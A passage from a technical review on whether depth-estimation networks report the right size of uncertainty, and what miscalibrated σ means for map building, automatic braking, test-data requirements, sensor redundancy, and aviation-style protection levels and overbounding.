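The constant *a* sets the overall size of the correction. If *b* is 1, the correction multiplies $\hat\sigma$ by the same factor for every pixel, and if *b* is below 1, the factor is larger for confident pixels. With the team's KITTI constants for MASt3R, *a* = 1.46 and *b* = 0.40, the correction multiplies $\hat\sigma$ by about 6.5 at a confidence of 2 and by about 17 at a confidence of 10. The constants for DUSt3R, 0.79 and 0.91, give smaller factors of 2.3 and 2.7. Since $\hat\sigma'$ still rises with $\hat\sigma$, the pixels' ranking by uncertainty stays the same.

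The team fitted the constants on half of each dataset's scenes and tested them on the other half. The median setting was wrong by a factor of 1.11, and 90% intervals covered 90.5% of pixels. When the team instead used typical constants from the other twelve datasets, as a user in a new environment might have to, the factor was 1.35, a large improvement on 2.4 for very little effort.

Coverage in individual scenes was still poor, missing the nominal level by more than five percentage points in about two thirds of the held-out scenes. The same confidence value corresponds to larger errors in some scenes than in others, and the errors are also distributed differently. With a separate multiplier for each scene, coverage was within five points of the nominal level in about 87% of scenes, but calculating the multiplier requires the scene's true geometry. Four published conformal methods that give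 more weight to similar calibration images didn't help. They measured similarity by the mix of confidence values in an image, which evidently doesn't indicate how large the errors are.

### Correcting σ without lidar

Kim and Huang studied the size of σ in monocular networks, including MonoProb and those of Poggi and colleagues. For a pixel with absolute error *e*, their main measure is:

$$r_{\text{med}} = \frac{\text{median}(e/\sigma)}{0.6745}$$

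The median absolute error of a Gaussian is 0.6745σ, so *r* is 1 if σ is the right size and 2 if it is half the right size. On KITTI, every uncertainty estimate tested was the wrong size, with *r* from about 0.6 to 6. Some of the estimates came from networks trained with lidar, so self-supervision isn't the only cause.

Their correction, MonoCal, has two parts. The first calculates a single multiplier from pairs of stereo images. A conventional matching algorithm estimates depth from each pair, and the software rescales these depths so that their median matches the network's. It then uses the difference between the two depths in place of the unknown error. For MonoProb, the median difference was about 1.36σ, and dividing by 0.6745 gives a multiplier of about 2.0. A multiplier calculated from lidar was 2.15.

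The stereo depths contain errors too, but these matter only if they change the median. For 16 of 17 uncertainty estimates on KITTI, the stereo multiplier was within 8% of the lidar multiplier. The exception was a network trained on indoor scenes. In normal use, the system still needs only one camera.

The second part deals with errors that vary between pixels. Kim and Huang retrain the network so that σ predicts where its depths differ from those of a second network with a different design. The two depths differ wherever at least one is wrong, unless both have the same error. They are closer to each other than either is to lidar, so the retrained σ is too small and needs its own stereo multiplier.

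| σ for MonoProb on KITTI | Median ratio | RMS ratio | Consistency error | Adaptivity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.94 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 0.19 |
| With lidar multiplier | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| With stereo multiplier | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Retrained, with stereo multiplier | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The consistency error is a median-based version of ENCE with 20 bins of σ. The adaptivity error uses 20 bins of true depth instead, after removing the best overall multiplier. Retraining reduced both errors to about a quarter of what they were with the stereo multiplier alone, and lowered the ratio in the nearest depth range from about three to 0.96. A separate multiplier for each level of σ lowered the consistency error to 0.06 without retraining, but the adaptivity error was still 0.14.

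The RMS ratio, which divides the root mean squared error by the square root of the mean σ², is less favourable. It was 0.70 after the full correction, so σ was about 1.4 times too large by this measure. The median describes the typical pixel, while the RMS ratio gives most weight to pixels with large errors or a large σ. Kim and Huang acknowledge that the RMS ratio reflects the calibration that matters in practice for software that assumes Gaussian errors. For such software, MonoCal turns an overconfident network into a somewhat underconfident one, which is probably safer but still not fully calibrated.

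The method is also less reliable outside KITTI. On two other driving datasets, Argoverse 1 and DrivingStereo, neither the stereo nor the lidar multiplier brought MonoProb's ratio to 1. nuScenes has no stereo pairs, and reusing the KITTI multiplier there left errors at 1.4 times σ. Kim and Huang retrained σ only on KITTI, and one of the three other network designs they tried showed no gain in adaptivity. They also aligned every image's depths with lidar before testing, so the ratios exclude errors in each image's overall scale.

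The claims about the size of σ are less settled than those about ranking because they come from two preprints, one by Deng and colleagues and one by Kim and Huang, whereas Poggi and colleagues' and Marsal and colleagues' papers appeared at peer-reviewed conferences. But the two preprints examine different kinds of network with different measures, and both find errors of a factor of two or more in common models. Deng and colleagues also cite a 2026 analysis by Hillemann and colleagues, which found VGGT's depth output overconfident on one dataset. The large variation between models and places matters more than the exact factors, because it means a user can't look up the right factor in a paper.

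### How mapping systems use the values

Robots and cars combine depth predictions from many images into a map. Several reconstruction systems discard every point whose confidence is below a fixed threshold. Deng and colleagues note that this assumes a given confidence means the same error in every scene. Suppose a system keeps points with a stated σ below 0.5 m. If errors match σ in one street but are three times σ in the next, the map of the second street will contain points with typical errors of up to 1.5 m, even if the ranking of points by σ within each street is perfect.

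Other systems use σ to weight measurements, usually by 1/σ². Suppose a camera measures the distance to a wall as 45 m with a stated σ of 1 m, although its true σ is 2 m, and another sensor measures 48 m with a correct σ of 1 m. The system gives both the same weight and reports 46.5 m with a σ of 0.7 m. With the correct σ, the camera would have a quarter of the other sensor's weight, and the result would be 47.4 m with a σ of 0.9 m. The error of the 46.5 m estimate has a true standard deviation of 1.1 m, so the equal weighting makes the estimate less accurate and its reported σ too small.

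If all measurements come from one network and every σ is too small by the same factor, the relative weights are still right, so the combined distance is correct but its σ is too small by that factor. If the factor differs between pixels, as it did in Deng and colleagues' audit, the relative weights are wrong. MP-SfM, which builds 3D models from photographs, converts a depth network's confidence into a standard deviation and uses it to weight each pixel's depth. If the most confident pixels are also the most overconfident, they get too much weight.

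Mapping software may also reject measurements that are too far from the map, for example by more than 3σ. If σ is correct and the errors are Gaussian, this removes about 0.3% of valid measurements. If σ is half the correct size, the limit is only 1.5 true standard deviations, and the software rejects about 13% of valid measurements.

Developers of mapping systems know that σ isn't always reliable. Many specify it by hand as a function of distance or sensor type. Kim and Huang describe four systems that use a learned σ, three of which recalibrate it first. MP-SfM, for example, multiplies it by a constant fitted on another dataset and sets a minimum that grows with distance. The minimum prevents a pixel with a very small σ from dominating the map, but the constant is less reliable the less that dataset resembles the place where the system operates.

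## What a braking decision requires of a distance estimate

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when its camera system predicts that an obstacle is 45 m ahead, with a σ of 3 m. The car takes 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². *Integrity-Gated Eco-CACC* (2026), a paper on cooperative driving at traffic lights, uses the standard formula for the distance a car needs to stop:

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

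Here *v* is the speed, *tᵣ* the reaction time and *a* the deceleration. The car covers 10 m while reacting and 28.6 m while braking, so it needs 38.6 m. The margin is 6.4 m, or 2.14σ. If the errors are Gaussian, the chance that the obstacle is already too close is about 1.6%. If the system is overconfident and the correct σ is 6 m, the chance is about 14%. Depth networks often understate their errors by a factor of two or more, so the second figure is realistic.

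The car covers the 6.4 m margin in 0.32 s, so the software has to decide quickly. Suppose its designers accept a 0.1% chance of braking too late. If the errors are Gaussian with a predicted σ of 3 m, the car must start braking when the predicted distance is 3.09σ more than the stopping distance, which is at 47.8 m. If the correct σ is 6 m, the chance of braking too late at that point is 6.1%, about 60 times what the designers accepted. If the predicted σ is 6 m when the correct value is 3 m, the car starts braking at 57.1 m, more than 9 m earlier than it has to.

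### Errors in the dangerous direction

A predicted distance that is too long can cause a collision, and the first metre of error adds the most to the impact speed. A car that starts braking 1 m too late hits the obstacle at 3.7 m/s (13 km/h), and one that starts 5 m too late hits it at 8.4 m/s (30 km/h).

A predicted distance that is too short causes needless braking. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to test automatic emergency braking, treats unintended braking as hazardous because the car behind may not stop in time. Designers therefore can't make a system safe just by inflating every σ.

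Most regression metrics treat errors in both directions alike. Suppose the system overestimates distances by 1 m on average, and its errors otherwise have the stated σ of 3 m. Coverage of the 90% intervals falls only from 90% to 88%, which a tester might accept. But the share of obstacles nearer than the lower end of the interval rises from 5% to 9.5%, and the chance that the obstacle in the example is too close rises from 1.6% to 3.5%. A braking system therefore needs a separate test of the lower quantiles.

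### Near obstacles and uncertain brakes

At 20 m/s, an error of 10 m in the distance to a lorry 150 m away makes no difference to the braking decision, but the same error at 45 m can cause a crash. An average over all pixels gives both errors equal weight. If errors grow with distance, as they usually do, far pixels also dominate the RMSE, so a network can improve its score while getting worse at 40 m. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes more generally how a car's perception can work overall and still be inadequate in one region around the vehicle. The region that matters depends on speed. With the same brakes and reaction time, the stopping distance is 4.3 m at 5 m/s and 79 m at 30 m/s, so testers should report results separately for distances close to the stopping distance at each speed.

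The stopping distance is itself uncertain. Karjol and Alawneh (2026), in *Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty*, simulated emergency stops from about 30 m/s with random variation in speed, road gradient, tyre friction, vehicle mass and air resistance. The mean stopping distance was 79.2 m, with a standard deviation of 12.2 m. A car that began braking at the mean distance from a stationary vehicle would hit it in about 47% of cases. Braking had to begin 111.1 m away to reduce the risk to 1%, and 122.7 m away to reduce it to 0.1%.

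The simulation treated the distance to the obstacle as exactly known, so the simulated variation in braking distance comes on top of σ. If the 28.6 m braking distance in the example varied by the same percentage, its standard deviation would be 4.4 m. Combining this with a σ of 3 m gives a total standard deviation of 5.3 m and raises the chance that the car can't stop in time from 1.6% to 11%. The 11% is probably too high, because most of the simulated variation comes from a standard deviation of 2 m/s in speed, and cars normally measure their own speed more precisely than that. Still, a correct σ for distance isn't enough to make the calculated risk correct.

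### The tail of the error distribution

The 1.6% also depends on the Gaussian assumption. The Laplace distribution is a common alternative, with a sharper peak and heavier tails. The table gives the chance that the obstacle is more than a given margin nearer than predicted, for the same σ of 3 m.

| Margin | Gaussian | Laplace | Laplace ÷ Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ (3 m) | 15.9% | 12.2% | 0.8 |
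| 2.14σ (6.4 m) | 1.6% | 2.4% | 1.5 |
| 3σ (9 m) | 0.13% | 0.72% | 5 |
| 5σ (15 m) | 0.00003% | 0.04% | 1,500 |

Whether the errors are assumed to be Gaussian or Laplace hardly matters at one standard deviation, but it matters a lot at five. To limit the risk to one in a million, the car needs a margin of 14 m if the errors are Gaussian and 28 m if they are Laplace.

A model that predicts Gaussian distributions can pass the usual checks even if its errors follow a Laplace distribution with the same σ. Its 90% intervals cover 90.2% of true distances, and it passes a test of variance calibration. To detect the mismatch, a tester would have to count misses far out in the tail, where they are rare.

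*Robust Gaussian Filtering using a Pseudo Measurement* (2015) argues that engineers assume Gaussian errors because it is convenient, not because they believe the assumption. An engineer who did believe it would have to bet at odds of 7 × 10¹⁴ to 1 that a measurement won't be more than eight standard deviations off. With a Laplace distribution, the odds would be about 82,000 to 1.

Very large errors occur in practice. *er.autopilot 1.0* (2023), which describes a self-driving racing car, compares the car's estimates of another car's position with satellite measurements. Errors along the track reached about 10 m when the cars were within 100 m of each other. Beyond 100 m, errors reached 98 m because only the radar still detected the other car and the tracking filter diverged on the banked track. These are extremes from a race track, so they don't show how often such errors would occur on a road.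 Satellite navigation also produces very large errors, and *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses a distribution wide enough to bound the tails.

### From pixels to an obstacle

An obstacle covers many pixels, and the car needs one distance for all of them. Suppose it covers 100 pixels, each with a predicted distance of 45 m and a correct σ of 3 m. If the errors of every two pixels have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average over *n* pixels is:

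$$\sigma_{\text{mean}} = \sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation falls to a tenth of its value, or 0.3 m. The 6.4 m margin is then more than 21 standard deviations, and the calculated risk is practically zero. If the correlation is 0.5, the standard deviation falls only to 0.71 of its value, or 2.1 m, and the risk is 0.13%. Adding more pixels hardly reduces the risk further, because the errors they share don't average out.

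Every pixel in this example has the right σ, so the network would pass any test of single pixels, however correlated their errors are. The correlation also matters if the software uses the nearest of the 100 pixels to be safe. With independent errors, that pixel's estimate would average 37.5 m, and the car would brake for an obstacle that is really 45 m away.

Strong correlation is likely in monocular depth estimation. Barbas Laina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalix*, a system that maps a robot's surroundings with one camera, describe the wrong overall scale of an image as the dominant failure. They model the true depth as the predicted depth multiplied by a scale factor *s*, which is the same for the whole image. If *s* is close to 1 and has a standard deviation of σₛ, and pixel *i* has a predicted depth *dᵢ* and its own independent error σᵢ, then:

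$$\text{Var}_i = \sigma_s^2 d_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Cov}_{ij} = \sigma_s^2\,d_i\,d_j \quad (i\neq j)$$

Suppose the scale is uncertain by 5% and each pixel also has an independent error of 2 m. At 45 m, the scale contributes 2.25 m, and the total σ is 3.0 m, as in the braking example. The errors at two pixels on the obstacle have a correlation of 0.56. Averaging 100 pixels almost eliminates the independent errors but leaves the 2.25 m scale error.

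Barbas Laina and colleagues add two outputs to an existing depth network, one for σₛ and one for each pixel's σᵢ. They train both on the joint likelihood of all pixels in an image, so the network can't treat a shared error as many small independent ones. Developers can also predict the uncertainty of the quantity used in the decision. *MonoMPC* (2025) uses a depth map to predict the mean and variance of a robot's smallest clearance from any obstacle along a planned path. A tester can then compare one prediction with one outcome without knowing how the pixels' errors are related.

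### Successive frames

The same problem arises when software combines images over time. A camera that takes 30 frames per second supplies about ten frames in the 0.32 s before the car has to brake. A Kalman filter normally assumes that measurement errors are independent. If it averages ten distances after correcting for the car's own motion, it calculates a σ of 0.95 m and a risk of less than one in 100 billion. But if an unfamiliar vehicle causes the network to make similar errors in every frame, with a correlation of 0.9, the correct σ is 2.9 m and the risk is 1.2%. Scalix accounts for shared errors within an image, but it treats the scale of each new frame as an independent measurement, so an error that persists from frame to frame could still make it overconfident.

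One remedy is to set wider intervals for each frame. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026) uses split conformal prediction to keep a robot that balances on a ball away from moving obstacles. Its coverage guarantee applies to each future time step separately. To cover all *N* steps with a total error rate of at most α, the designer can use α/*N* for each step, no matter how the errors are correlated. For 20 steps and 95% coverage overall, each step may miss only 0.25% of the time. This requires at least 399 calibration cases per step and, if the errors are Gaussian, makes the intervals about 54% wider than 95% intervals for a single step.

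Whether errors occur in a row can matter more than how often they occur. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) examines a self-driving car that follows another vehicle and sometimes fails to detect it. Detecting the vehicle more often reduced collisions only until the detection rate reached about 75%. The length of the longest gap between detections had a much larger effect. *The missing link* (2021) gives the example of a car turning left across oncoming traffic, where repeated errors in an approaching vehicle's position can produce a wrong speed estimate. Rain or snow can cause a series of such errors.

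*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) requires a perception system to reach stable confidence before the car comes within its stopping distance of an obstacle. If the confidence then drops suddenly, the car may stop braking too early. A test of distance estimates should therefore treat each whole approach to an obstacle as one case and record whether the car would have braked in time.

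### A yes-or-no question with a moving limit

The braking decision depends on whether the obstacle is closer than the stopping distance. This is a yes-or-no question, so testers can check the predicted probabilities as they would a classifier's. Among 1,000 obstacles with a stated 1.6% chance of being too close, 16 should be too close, give or take four. Many of the rival definitions of calibration are also the same for yes-or-no questions.

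However, the limit changes with speed and road surface. The table shows the effect on the same prediction of 45 m with a Gaussian σ of 3 m.

| Speed | Braking | Stopping distance | Chance that the obstacle is too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 m/s | 7 m/s² | 32.1 m | 0.0009% |
| 20 m/s | 7 m/s² | 38.6 m | 1.6% |
| 20 m/s | 6 m/s² | 43.3 m | 29% |
| 22 m/s | 7 m/s² | 45.6 m | 58% |
| 20 m/s | 5 m/s² | 50.0 m | 95% |

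A classifier trained for a limit of 38.6 m is useless on a wet road where the limit is 50 m. Developers could add speed and friction to its inputs, but they would then need training examples for every combination. A predictive distribution for distance works for any limit, as long as it is calibrated at all of them.

ECE would also be a poor measure here. If 99% of obstacles are far beyond the limit and the classifier is right about those, its ECE can't exceed 1%, however wrong it is about the rest. But a small calibration error matters when the acceptable risk is small, since an error of two percentage points can mean that a stated risk of 1.6% is really 3.6%. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) addresses this problem for doctors who treat a patient if the predicted risk exceeds a threshold. It derives a more cautious threshold from the largest calibration error that the doctor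 considers possible. For a car, this would mean braking at a lower stated risk, which would cause more needless stops.

### Threshold calibration

Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, define a form of calibration for decisions like this one. It is stricter than quantile calibration but weaker than distribution calibration. Let *F_X*(*y*₀) be the predicted probability that the target is at most *y*₀. Then, for every limit *y*₀, every probability α and every *c* between 0 and 1:

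$$P\bigl(F_X(Y)\le c \,\big|\, F_X(y_0)\le\alpha\bigr) = c$$

In the braking case, *y*₀ is 38.6 m, and α could be 2%. The condition covers the cases in which the stated chance of being too close is at most 2%, so the car doesn't brake. Among these cases, true distances must fall below each predicted quantile at the stated rate. Sahoo and colleagues prove that the same then holds for the cases in which the car brakes.

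Suppose a system's predictions for 10,000 obstacles are right in total but wrong within each group:

| Decision | Obstacles | Predicted to be too close | Actually too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't brake | 9,000 | 45 | 90 |
| Brake | 1,000 | 600 | 555 |
| Total | 10,000 | 645 | 645 |

The car fails to brake for twice as many dangerous obstacles as predicted. If each such failure costs 50 units and each needless stop costs 1, the predicted cost is 45 × 50 + 400 = 2,650, but the true cost is 90 × 50 + 445 = 4,945. Sahoo and colleagues call the difference between predicted and true average cost the reliability gap. They prove that a model is threshold-calibrated exactly when this gap is zero for every limit, α and choice of costs. The cost depends only on how often each kind of mistake occurs, and a threshold-calibrated model predicts both rates correctly.

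Their recalibration method finds the combination of *y*₀ and α with the largest calibration error and splits the predictions into two groups there. It then relabels the quantiles separately in each group. The method repeats these steps until no error exceeds a chosen tolerance ε, and the number of rounds grows at most in proportion to 1/ε². With a finite recalibration set, the guarantee holds only for that set, so the team tested the method experimentally on new data.

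The experiments covered how long patients stay in hospital, regional wealth estimated from satellite images, and four UCI tables. Each dataset was tested with 2,500 simulated decision makers, combining 50 limits with 50 cost ratios. Threshold calibration reduced the reliability gap more than the alternatives did, without making the decisions noticeably worse. Quantile calibration was unreliable, and on the Protein table it widened the gap at some limits. Distribution calibration worked for a model that predicts Gaussians, but for a model with more flexible distributions it widened the gap and led to worse decisions, probably because too few predictions resembled each other.

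None of the data came from driving, and the costs were too evenly balanced for a braking decision. The most lopsided cost ratio was 19 to 1, and α ranged from 5% to 95%. A braking threshold of 2% or 0.1% stated risk falls outside that range, and far fewer cases are available there for recalibration. The theorem also assumes the same limit for every input. A developer can meet this assumption by predicting the margin, which is the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance at the current speed, so that the limit is always zero.

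Threshold calibration doesn't make a model useful or safe for every group. Sahoo and colleagues point out that a model that predicts the same overall distribution for every input is threshold-calibrated. The earlier model, which is overconfident about pedestrians because it gives them the same mixture of errors as vehicles, is also threshold-calibrated. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021), which develops the same idea for classifiers, warns that the guarantee applies to average losses, not individual decisions.

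A cost that depends only on whether the car stops in time also leaves out the speed at which the car hits the obstacle. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) extends the approach to a wider range of losses, so the approach may eventually account for impact speed.

### How many trials a proof takes

Even a well-chosen test needs a great deal of data to prove that failures are rare. If a system fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials show no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit for *p*:

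$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Showing that a car misjudges fewer than one obstacle in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. A system that only just meets the target would pass such a test 5% of the time. A system ten times better than required would still fail about one test in four. Betschinske and colleagues add that testers may not simply extend a failed test until the result improves, because this raises the chance of accepting an unsafe system.

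The trials must also be independent. Three images of a million pixels each supply three million errors but show only three scenes. Three million video frames, or about 28 hours at 30 frames per second, amount to only about 33,000 trials if the car takes three seconds to approach each obstacle and makes nearly the same error throughout.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, estimate how much test data it would take to show directly that a car's perception is safer than a human driver. German roads had about one death per 250 million km in 2019. In the most favourable case, they count one independent frame for every 10 m of driving, require a tenth of the human death rate, and allow perception to cause half of the remaining deaths. Statistical proof requires three times as much data again, which brings the total to 1.5 trillion frames.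 Labelling them by hand would cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's annual output. Lidar can supply true distances without human labelling, so testing depth estimates would cost less per frame, but it wouldn't need fewer frames.

Some tests split a rare event into two more common ones. For example, a car brakes needlessly only if it first predicts a collision that wouldn't happen, and most of these false predictions don't lead to braking. Suppose needless braking may occur at most once in 10 million km. A direct test requires 30 million km without any needless braking. If at most one false prediction in 1,000 leads to braking, the tester only has to show that false predictions occur less than once in 10,000 km, which takes roughly 37,000 km if none occurs.

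Proving the figure of one in 1,000 takes about 3,700 false predictions, none of which leads to braking. At one false prediction per 10,000 km, the car would have to drive 37 million km to collect them. Betschinske and colleagues discuss using recordings from older cars instead, but the tester must then show that the new system would make similar false predictions from those recordings. They also assess ten ways of reducing road tests, including simulation and extreme value statistics, and conclude that all have substantial shortcomings and none can fully replace driving on real roads.

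### Redundant sensors and system-level tests

Developers can reply that a distance estimate doesn't have to be this reliable by itself, because a car may also have radar, lidar or a second camera network. If two systems each miss one dangerous obstacle in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will miss only one in a million. Testing each system then takes only about 3,700 trials. The requirement on the tail also becomes easier to meet, because reducing the risk to one in 1,000 takes a smaller margin than reducing it to one in a million: 3.1σ instead of 4.8σ with Gaussian errors, and 4.4σ instead of 9.3σ with Laplace errors.

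Correlated failures take away most of this advantage. Gottschalk and colleagues show that if each system fails with probability *p* and the failures have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both fail is approximately:

$$p_{\text{both}} \approx \rho\,p + p^2$$

| Correlation of failures | Both fail, if each fails once in 1,000 | Failure rate allowed per system for one joint failure in a million | Trials per system |
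|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,700 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 37,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1.8 million |

Proving that the correlation is low enough to ignore takes about three million pairs of observations, roughly as many trials as testing the whole car directly.

In the team's experiments, the failures of two networks that classified small images had correlations of 0.57 to 0.74. Using different training data lowered the correlation, while using a different network design had hardly any effect. Training the networks to make different mistakes could bring it down to zero, but also made them less accurate. Giving each network a different view of the same three-dimensional digit helped more, though not enough to achieve the savings that independence would allow. The team acknowledges that results from these toy problems don't directly apply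 to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ much more from each other. Fog and darkness affect a camera more than a radar, so the correlation between the failures of such sensors may well be lower. The experiments are a good reason to measure that correlation, but not to assume that redundancy fails.

*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* recommends judging redundancy by the conditions and failures it covers, since different sensors preserve different parts of the information. The number of sensors is a poor guide to protection. If only the radar works in fog, the car has no redundancy in fog, however many cameras it has.

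Redundant sensors can also disagree, and *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) points out that the car still has to work out which one is right. If the camera system predicts 45 m and the radar measures 36 m, the car can use the shorter distance to be safe. But if each sensor causes one needless stop per 1,000 km, a car that brakes whenever either reading calls for it makes about two. Requiring both to agree nearly eliminates needless stops, but the car then fails to brake whenever either sensor misses the obstacle. A calibrated σ for each sensor helps show whether a 9 m difference is within the expected errors or means that something has failed.

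Tests of the complete car also provide evidence, because they include the software that plans and carries out the braking. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) calculates accident risk from assumed failure rates and finds that failures of the driving software and its safety monitors matter far more than failures of perception. In one of its settings, the driving software fails once in a million cases when perception works and once in 1,000 when it doesn't. Perception failures then contribute more than half of the risk if they occur in more than 0.1% of cases. The finding therefore holds only if perception is already very reliable, which a developer would first have to prove.

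## Error limits in satellite navigation and glucose monitoring

Aviation and medicine already regulate errors in continuous quantities. Like the braking car, an aircraft landing by satellite navigation relies on an estimate, in this case of its height, whose error is unknown, and there are only seconds to react if it is wrong. People who inject insulin similarly rely on a glucose reading. Aviation rules require a new error bound for every position, while glucose rules limit how often a device may be wrong over many readings.

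### Protection levels and alert limits

Aviation rules use four terms:

- The **alert limit** is the largest position error that is tolerable for a given procedure.
- The **protection level** is a bound that the receiver calculates for its current position. The true error may exceed it only with a tiny specified probability, even if a satellite has a fault that nobody has detected.
- The **integrity risk** is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit without a warning.
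- The **time to alert** is the longest permitted delay between the error becoming too large and the warning.

The receiver can't measure its own error, so it compares the protection level with the alert limit. If the protection level is larger, it declares the service unavailable and the crew has to navigate by other means. In *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) stress that bounds should also be tight, because an overly cautious bound is safe but makes the system unavailable more often.

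In the LPV-200 landing procedure, satellite navigation guides an aircraft down to 200 feet (61 m) above the runway, where the pilot must see the runway or abandon the landing. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets the error limits for this procedure in Annex 10 to its founding convention.

| Requirement for LPV-200 | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Error in 95% of cases | 16 m | 4 m |
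| Alert limit | 40 m | 35 m |
| Integrity risk | 2 in 10 million per approach | (both directions together) |
| Time to alert | 6 s | 6 s |

Ground stations monitor the satellites and broadcast corrections, along with the data the receiver needs to calculate σ for its height. The vertical protection level is 5.33σ, which a Gaussian error exceeds once in 10 million cases. If σ is 4 m, the protection level is 21 m and the approach can continue. If a satellite drops out and σ rises to 7 m, the protection level becomes 37 m and the receiver withdraws vertical guidance, even if the height is accurate to within a metre. A jet on a normal approach descends about 22 m during the six seconds allowed for a warning.

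### Overbounding

Real errors rarely follow a Gaussian distribution that far into the tail. Suppose 99% of errors come from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m and 1% from one with a standard deviation of 3 m. The overall standard deviation is 1.04 m, so a model that always predicts this standard deviation is variance-calibrated. Its protection level would be 5.5 m, but errors exceed 5.5 m about once in 1,500 cases, or 6,500 times as often as intended.

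Aviation engineers solve this by overbounding. They replace the real error distribution with a wider one, usually Gaussian, that has at least as much probability in both tails. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the real error and *F*ₒ that of the overbound, the condition is:

$$F(x)\le F_o(x)\ \text{ where } F(x)\le \tfrac12, \qquad F(x)\ge F_o(x)\ \text{ where } F(x)\ge \tfrac12$$

In the example, a Gaussian with a σ of 3 m satisfies this condition and gives a protection level of 16 m, which errors exceed only about once in a billion cases. But the overbound is badly calibrated by the usual measures. Its 90% intervals contain 99.9% of the errors, and its ENCE is 0.65. A benchmark based on ENCE would rank the dangerous description above the safe one. The miscalibration is deliberate, because underestimating the tail can be fatal, whereas overestimating it only makes the service less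 available.

A position error is the sum of several errors, such as those from the atmosphere, reflections off buildings and the satellite clock. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Context-conditioned Gaussian Overbounds for Convolution-Based Uncertainty Propagation*, point out that ordinary prediction intervals can't simply be added. If each of two independent errors is zero in 90% of cases and 10 m in the rest, an interval containing only zero is a valid 90% interval for each error, but both are zero in just 81% of cases. Splitting the permitted error rate between the sources is safe, but the resulting interval can be much wider than necessary. For ten independent Gaussian errors of equal size, adding ten 99% intervals gives a 90% interval for the sum that is about five times as wide as it needs to be.

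If errors are independent and their distributions are symmetric with a single peak, engineers can overbound their sum by adding the variances of the individual Gaussian overbounds. For example, two overbounds with standard deviations of 3 m combine into one with a standard deviation of 4.2 m. For biased or lopsided errors, engineers use a pair of Gaussians, one to bound the left tail and one to bound the right.

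A Gaussian has some probability beyond the largest error in any data set, where the observed distribution has none. A Gaussian that bounds the left tail in the paired method therefore fails the condition at the far right end. Engineers allow for this by multiplying the bound by 1 + ε, where ε is a small "excess mass". These factors multiply when errors are added, so ten errors, each with an ε of 1%, raise the bound on the total risk by about 10%.

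A single overbound for all conditions has to cover the worst of them. Liu and colleagues instead train a neural network to output a separate overbound for each context, such as the surroundings of a receiver in a city. The training loss penalizes unnecessary width and bounds that are too narrow at selected quantiles. In tests on synthetic data and three kinds of satellite error, the bounds were tighter than those of earlier methods and remained conservative. However, the guarantee applies at the selected quantiles, and extends between them only under three assumptions about how regular the distributions are. A data set of ordinary size is also too small to show what happens once in 10 million cases, so the far tail still depends on the Gaussian assumption.

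### Landing by camera

Several research groups want to use cameras as a backup when satellite signals are jammed or weak. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes networks trained to find the four corners of a runway in an image and to predict a σ for each coordinate. The software can calculate the aircraft's position and orientation from the corners' places in the image and their known real-world locations. The team trained the networks on 10,093 images from LARD, a public dataset of runway images, and used another 1,261 for validation.

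The network that Valentin and colleagues examined most closely had a mean error of 0.80 pixels. They call its uncertainty well calibrated, though slightly overconfident, and suggest widening every σ by about 20% for safety-critical use. They show calibration as a curve without coverage figures, but if every σ does need to be 20% wider and the errors are Gaussian, 90% intervals cover about 83% of outcomes. Errors would also exceed 5.33σ about 90 times as often as they should, which matters greatly for a protection level even though the fault looks minor on a calibration curve.

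In an Airbus-led study, *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) measured coverage, though mainly on photographs of people. Their method adds a predictive distribution to each keypoint of a trained network without changing the network's predictions, so developers might not have to certify it again. For one large network, rescaling a Gaussian distribution improved ENCE from 0.154 to 0.081, but the average gap between nominal and actual coverage grew from 2.5 to 6.0 percentage points. A Student-*t* distribution, which has heavier tails, reduced the gap to 0.2 points. The team also applied the method to runway keypoints. Runway corners are easier to define than knees and ankles, so errors in locating them may have lighter tails.

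A network that is well calibrated on familiar images can still make gross mistakes. Valentin and colleagues therefore borrowed a check called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) from satellite receivers. Four corners supply eight coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns, which leaves two numbers to check consistency. In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too near. No aircraft position fits those corners, so the differences between predicted and recalculated corners become very large relative to σ. When the team introduced the same mistake into all the validation images, the check clearly separated the altered images from the normal ones.

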